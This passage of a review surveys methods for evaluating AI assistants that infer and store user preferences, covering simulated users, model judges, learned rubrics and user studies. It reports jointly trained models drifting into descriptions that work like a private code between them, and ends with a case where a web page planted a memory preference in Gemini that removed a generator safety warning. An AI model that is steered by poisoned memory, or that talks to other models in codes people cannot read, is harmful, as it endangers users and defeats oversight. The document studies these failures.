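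Repeated runs are as important here as in substitution. When Clifford and colleagues had two models apply the same principle to the same pair of responses, the models disagreed about which response it favoured in about 28% of cases. But when they reran a single model, its answer changed in 19.5% of cases. An evaluator who skipped the rerun would greatly overestimate how differently the models interpret the principles.

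Chen and colleagues ran the largest of these transfer tests, using POPI's descriptions with eight models that were not used in training. The table shows how often a judge preferred a model's personalised text to its unpersonalised text, averaged over the eight models.

| In the prompt | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's earlier choices | 63.1% | 62.9% | 43.0% |
| Untrained description | 55.8% | 54.3% | 47.6% |
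| POPI's description | 70.8% | 79.9% | 52.6% |

POPI's descriptions failed in some cases that the averages don't show. On role-play, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote worse text with POPI's descriptions than with no description, with a win rate of 38%. On explanations, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with the untrained descriptions than with POPI's.

A description that predicts a user's choices in one kind of task may not predict them in another. Liu and colleagues used descriptions that AlignXplore+ had inferred from choices between forum responses to predict which news articles the same users would pick. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 57.9% for descriptions by the untrained model. When they instead used descriptions inferred from news choices to predict choices between forum responses, accuracy was 51.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Clicks on news articles evidently reveal little about how someone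 likes to be answered, and a test on news alone would not have shown this.

Training on results can also turn the description into a private code between two models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't rule this out. In their main method, the assistant stays fixed while the other model learns to write descriptions. When they trained the two in alternation, the descriptions grew from 223 tokens to 2,048. With these longer descriptions, the retrained assistant had a win rate of 55%, but the original assistant had a win rate of only 17%, compared with 53% when it used descriptions from the main method.

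Joint training doesn't always have this effect. PLUS also trains two models together, yet its descriptions were useful to GPT-4o, which wasn't part of that training. With a description in the prompt, GPT-4o's responses to 308 new users beat its default responses 72% of the time. A model trained on preferences that users had stated in a survey judged the responses, so the result depends on how well that model represents those preferences.

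Even a description that transfers may be hard for people to read, like the garbled prompt about stars that Melamed and colleagues found. POPI's training penalizes drifting too far from the original model's writing. Chen and colleagues checked the resulting vocabulary and found that 99.8% of the tokens were common English words, with no strings of symbols or repeated letters. That rules out gibberish, but ordinary words can still form a description that means more to a model than to a person. A stricter check would have people predict the user's choices from the descriptions, as the models do.

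## Measuring with real users, who have no written answer key

Real users have no written statement of their true preference, and many would struggle to write one. That rules out the oracle baseline and every score that needs f*, including BERTScore, checklist F1 and PPCM. Evaluators can still use users' edits to drafts, choices between answers, ratings and occasional corrections to the stored description.

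### Edits, choices, ratings and corrections

An edit shows that the user wanted something changed, but a user may leave a draft untouched because it was good or because they were in a hurry. When Gröner and Chiou compared simulated users with real ones, they excluded 16 people who left their first summary unchanged. They assumed that a draft written before the assistant had learned anything must need edits, but some of those people may have liked the summary as it was.

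Edits also don't come with reasons. Someone who deletes a product's release date may dislike dates in summaries, or may have thought this one didn't matter.

Choosing between two answers takes less effort, but people don't always make the same choice again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. A description that predicted every first choice correctly would have been right about only 68% of the second ones. The choices alone don't show whether these people had changed their minds or had no strong preference to begin with.

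A rating measures the user's satisfaction, not whether the assistant learned anything. In Gröner and Chiou's study, people rated summaries for managers about 23 points higher (out of 100) than summaries for children, whichever method the assistant used. GPT-4o's ordinary style is already close to a business memo, so an assistant that learned nothing would have looked fairly good to the managers' group.

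The only direct evidence about a stored description is a user's correction to it. If a user changes "likes formal emails" to "likes formal emails to clients", the evaluator learns what was wrong. But the user has to open the file first, so a line may go uncorrected just because the user never read it.

All four kinds of evidence go out of date. A user who wanted terse answers during a busy month may want longer ones afterwards, so a description that fits the whole record could be wrong about what the user wants now. Scoring the description only on what the user does after the assistant wrote it would help reveal this error.

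### The human checks of PRELUDE and PROSE

Gao and colleagues ran two small tests of CIPHER's summaries with people. In one, seven evaluators from their personal network picked the higher-quality text in each pair, and the majority vote decided the winner. Each comparison used 15 pairs, three for each document source, all from the last 50 rounds. CIPHER beat an assistant whose prompt included the user's past edits as examples in 11 of 15 pairs (73.3%). The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 89%, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

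CIPHER's reported win rate against the oracle was 23.7%. That can't be a share of 15 majority votes, since three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%, so at least one of the reported details is probably wrong. The direction is plausible because the oracle should win most pairs.

In the other test, three people edited a mixture of 20 outputs from CIPHER and the oracle without knowing which was which. They were shown the true preference and told to leave a text alone if it already fitted. Each person's edits totalled, on average, 211 tokens for CIPHER and 98 for the oracle. They left 60% of CIPHER's texts and 76.7% of the oracle's unchanged.

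With people, CIPHER's edit cost was about twice the oracle's, compared with five times in the main experiment on summaries, which used the simulated user. People also made smaller edits. If half of the 20 texts were CIPHER's, people changed about 21 tokens in each, compared with 165 per round for the simulated user. Some of that difference could come from which texts were chosen, because CIPHER improves over the rounds.

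In Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' evaluation of PROSE, 16 people preferred the combination of description and earlier texts to CIPHER 91.8% of the time, and to the earlier texts alone 69.4% of the time. Each comparison used 20 items, with five runs for each of four preferences. The participants were aged 19 to 58, and three were machine learning researchers.

The 69.4% is the more useful figure for judging descriptions because both assistants in that comparison had the same examples, so the description was the main difference between them. The description evidently added something people could notice, although the two assistants' PPCM scores were only four points apart on the scale between the baselines. But with just four preferences, a few that happened to suit PROSE could have produced much of the result.

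These tests compare outputs, and no participant judged whether an inferred description was right. A vague or partly false description could have won if it led to better writing. GPT-4 or GPT-4o, not the participants, played the users. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call for a full-scale human trial.

*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. In its user study, 19 participants solved problems over three sessions with a standard assistant and with one that had a memory. With memory, conversations needed fewer turns as the sessions went on, and participants rated the assistant higher on following and retaining their preferences. However, the participants did have an answer key, because they had adopted a set of preferences for the study and made sure the assistant kept to it.

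### How simulated users differ from people

Most experiments on preference inference use simulated users because real ones are slow and expensive. Gröner and Chiou tested this substitution directly with a simplified version of PRELUDE. The assistant summarised Wikipedia articles for a fixed audience, and the user revised the summaries. One version of the assistant did not learn from the edits, another had the last five pairs of drafts and edits in its prompt, and a third kept a running list of inferred preferences.

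In the simulation, GPT-4o played users writing for four audiences and worked through 20 articles. After a single edit, both learning methods beat the assistant that learned nothing, but they then stopped improving. The human version had 10 articles and two audiences, busy managers and young children watching television. Of the 76 people recruited, 64 finished and 30 remained after exclusions.

Gröner and Chiou conclude that the learning methods gave people no benefit, the opposite of what the simulation suggested. Between the first article and the last, results did not improve significantly for the assistant that learned nothing (nine people) or the one with past edits in its prompt (13 people). They did improve for the assistant with the running list, but all eight people in that group seemed to have just cut sentences. That method also took longer to load, which may have led the more careful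 participants to quit.

Their comparison of the edited texts helps to explain why. These are the averages for summaries aimed at children:

| | Edited by people | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 87.6 | 157.3 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 63.6 | 76.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.66 |

GPT-4o does not get tired, and it wrote in a more extreme and consistent style than people did, full of "little adventurers" and exclamation marks. Such a style is easy to infer from one example. People made smaller and less regular changes, so each edit revealed less about what they wanted.

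The study is too small to show that preference inference fails with people. A method could help and still show no significant gain among 13 participants, and both learning methods were simpler than CIPHER or PROSE. Adding back the 16 people who hadn't changed their first summary didn't change the conclusions about the methods, but the participants were writing for an assigned audience and had been told not to take too long. It is safer to conclude that results with simulated users can greatly overstate how well a method works with real ones.

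Simulated users do better at simple verdicts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that can ask what an ambiguous question means before answering it. Nine annotators read logged conversations and judged, as if they had asked the question themselves, whether the final answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations.

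Most of that agreement was on good answers. The annotators accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user accepted, but also 10 of the 18 it rejected. They were sometimes too lenient, since six of the disputed answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Others were acceptable, but the simulated user had judged them too strictly. A simulated user like this would tend to ask an assistant for corrections that a person wouldn't bother with.

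### Do model judges agree with people?

The same annotators compared pairs of final answers, which tests the model judge that scored those answers. They called the two equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In 41 of the other 57 (72%, 95% interval 59% to 82%), the judge gave the higher score to the answer the annotators preferred. The judge did better than chance but was far from reliable on any single pair.

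*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar figure from 175 pairs of conversations, each rated by two people. Leaving out ties, two model judges agreed with the people 76.3% of the time on average, while the people agreed with each other only 65.1% of the time. The judges called ties in just 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs, compared with 22% of the people's ratings. A benchmark that uses such judges will pick winners in many cases where people see no difference.

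All these annotators were judging on behalf of someone else. Agreement with them shows that a judge rates a text much as an outsider would, but an outsider can't see a personal preference. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, two annotators rated how satisfied a user would be with the results of 22 tasks. They agreed more with an outside model judge than with a simulated user whose prompt contained the full need. Yet the simulated user's ratings better separated successful results from failures. The annotators and the outside judge may have agreed partly because they lacked the same information.

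Agreement is much lower when people judge answers meant for them. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared pairs of answers to their own questions, one written with their stored memories and one without. On the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, a GPT-5.2 judge that could read the memories matched their choice 58.1% of the time. Always picking the answer without memories would have matched 55.0% of the time.

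The judge's errors were also biased toward answers that used memories. When shown the two answers in both orders, it chose the one that used memories in 67.2% of pairs, while the participants did so in 45.0%. Tuning an assistant to score well with this judge would probably make it mention the user's personal details too often. The judge's accuracy is less poor than it looks, because people who had expressed a strong preference repeated it only 74% of the time, but it could still be much better.

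### One model in every role

GPT-4o was both the user and the judge throughout PLUME, and in some experiments it was also the assistant, so one misreading could affect all three roles. Suppose GPT-4o misinterprets "be highly inquisitive" as an instruction to fill an email with rhetorical questions. As the user, it writes such emails, and as the assistant, it easily infers the preference from them. As the judge, it gives +2 to another email full of rhetorical questions. The scores would be excellent even though the emails would disappoint a person who wanted real curiosity about the reader.

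In Gröner and Chiou's simulation, when the audience was managers, the assistant that learned nothing did about as well as the two that learned. GPT-4o's default summary was probably close to what GPT-4o predicts a manager would want, so the simulated user had little reason to object.

The PLUME results give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Given the true preference, even the small Qwen model scored almost the same as GPT-4o on emails, so the judge didn't noticeably underrate another company's model. But when the models had to infer the preference with PROSE, GPT-4o outscored even the larger Qwen model. GPT-4o may be better at inference, or it may have an advantage in reading its own writing. Repeating the comparison with a different model as the user would help to tell which.

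Using two judges from different companies gives some protection. *Remembered as Brief* counted an omission only if both judges found it. One judge came from the same family as a model under test and was stricter with that model than with any other, so shared origins don't always produce favouritism. But a judge can't correct a misunderstanding it shares with the model it is judging.

### Rubrics learned from a user's own history

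An evaluator can try to learn each user's standards from what the user has written, instead of relying on a general judge. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called PARL. A language model reads some of a user's past texts and proposes a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. PARL then drops criteria that the user's texts don't consistently meet.

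Criteria such as "is clear" would survive that step, and they would fit almost anyone. PARL therefore trains the model that writes the rubrics to separate the user's next text from imitations by other personalised models. Leaving out two scaling factors, the reward in one version is

reward = S(own) × Π σ(κ[S(own) − S(imitation)])

S is the average probability that a text meets each criterion, Π multiplies the terms for all the imitations, σ is the same function as in POPI's reward, and κ sets how sharply the reward responds to a gap between scores. Suppose the user's text scores 0.9, two imitations score 0.6 and 0.9, and κ is 10. The terms are 0.95 and 0.5, so the reward is 0.43. The imitation that matches the user's score roughly halves the reward, which pushes the model to find criteria that this imitation fails.

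Qiu and colleagues tested the rubrics on new texts. This table shows the share of texts that met every criterion in the user's rubric:

| Task | User's own text | Best imitation | Text without personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily rejected generic text, but they barely separated the user's text from the best imitation. Either the imitations were nearly as good as the user's text, or the rubrics missed what distinguished them. Training on imitations did matter. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded the model only for writing criteria that the user's text meets, all or nearly all texts passed on two of the tasks, including the generic ones. A model judge that read the same history and gave one overall score rated some imitations of Reddit posts above the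 user's own.

A rubric of this kind measures whether a text sounds like the user, but people may want something else from an assistant. Someone who writes rambling reviews might be happy with a concise draft, which would score poorly on the rubric. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that only the user can ultimately define the user's preferences, and that PARL treats those preferences as fixed. If the assistant's description and the rubric are based on the same texts, both may also contain the same misreading, so the evaluator should hold back some of the user's texts.

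*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A model judge scores each pair on about a dozen features, and a simple statistical model learns how much weight to give each feature. The weighted scores predicted new participants' strong preferences 72.8% of the time, compared with 59.6% for a judge that had the same criteria but no learned weights. The two largest weights were for headings and length, which have little to do with memory.

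Those weights are the same for everybody, so they can show that people in general dislike unwarranted assumptions, but not how much personal detail one particular person wants. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) trains an assistant on simulated users and then tests it with people. It similarly concludes that learning from a whole population can find the dimensions on which preferences vary, but can't fully determine how each user wants them applied.

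### Showing users the description

A user can also read the description and say whether it is right. Gao et al. and Aroca-Ouellette et al. both count this as an advantage of written preferences, but their human evaluations didn't test it.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) come closest to checking inferred preferences with real users. They built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and lists what a language model could infer about them, with links to the messages behind each inference. Eighteen regular users reviewed 215 of these inferences, covering interests, habits, relationships and goals as well as preferences. On average they were more curious than upset, but most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable.

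The discomfort had two sources that call for different repairs. Some inferences were wrong or distorted, and participants wanted to correct or remove them. Others were accurate, but participants didn't want the system to use them or didn't think they were worth knowing. An evaluator who counted every deletion as an inference error would therefore mark some accurate inferences as wrong. Participants were also much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using an inference than with the company that runs the assistant using it.

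People can thus confirm whether a statement about them is true and whether they want it kept, but it is harder for them to notice what is missing. In one example from Gröner and Chiou, a participant adapting a summary for children cut it to two sentences. The assistant inferred 11 preferences, including brevity, simpler words, "consistent use of present tense" and fewer release dates. Most of these describe the edit reasonably well, so the participant might approve them, but none mentions children.

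A true description can also be useless to the assistant. Another inferred preference in that study was that the user had "shortened the summary significantly". This was correct, and any user would confirm it, but later summaries didn't get shorter. The description didn't include the length of either version, so it gave the assistant no target.

People can therefore approve a description of themselves and still dislike the answers it leads to. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could edit their memory profiles before submitting them, so they could remove anything false. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer written with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer written without them in 41.9%. When the prompt encouraged the assistant to use personal context wherever possible, they preferred the answer with memories in 34.6% and the one without in 49.3%. *Memory-Aware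 Reward Modeling* selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

The harm is harder to spot when the description makes an answer leave something out. *Remembered as Brief* tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, with and without the stored line "Prefers short, simple answers". A user who had said this would have no reason to correct it. But with the line stored, the share of answers that left out critical information rose for every model, from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and by more for Gemini. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

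The models also wrote such notes themselves. After an unrelated chat in which the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers and forms, they recorded this as a general trait in 78% to 100% of cases. Four of the five models then left out critical information more often than with neutral memory, by 5 to 14 percentage points. The remark doesn't account for all of this increase, because only DeepSeek showed a clear increase over the same chat without the remark.

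A review screen could let users judge the effects of a stored preference by showing two answers to the same question, one written with the preference and one without. The question would have to be one where the preference matters. In one test question, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain. When a web page had planted a preference in Gemini's memory for very short answers without warnings, its whole reply was "Under an eave or awning." Without the planted preference, the answer opened with a warning never to run the generator indoors or in an attached garage, so a user who saw both answers would know that the preference had removed the warning.
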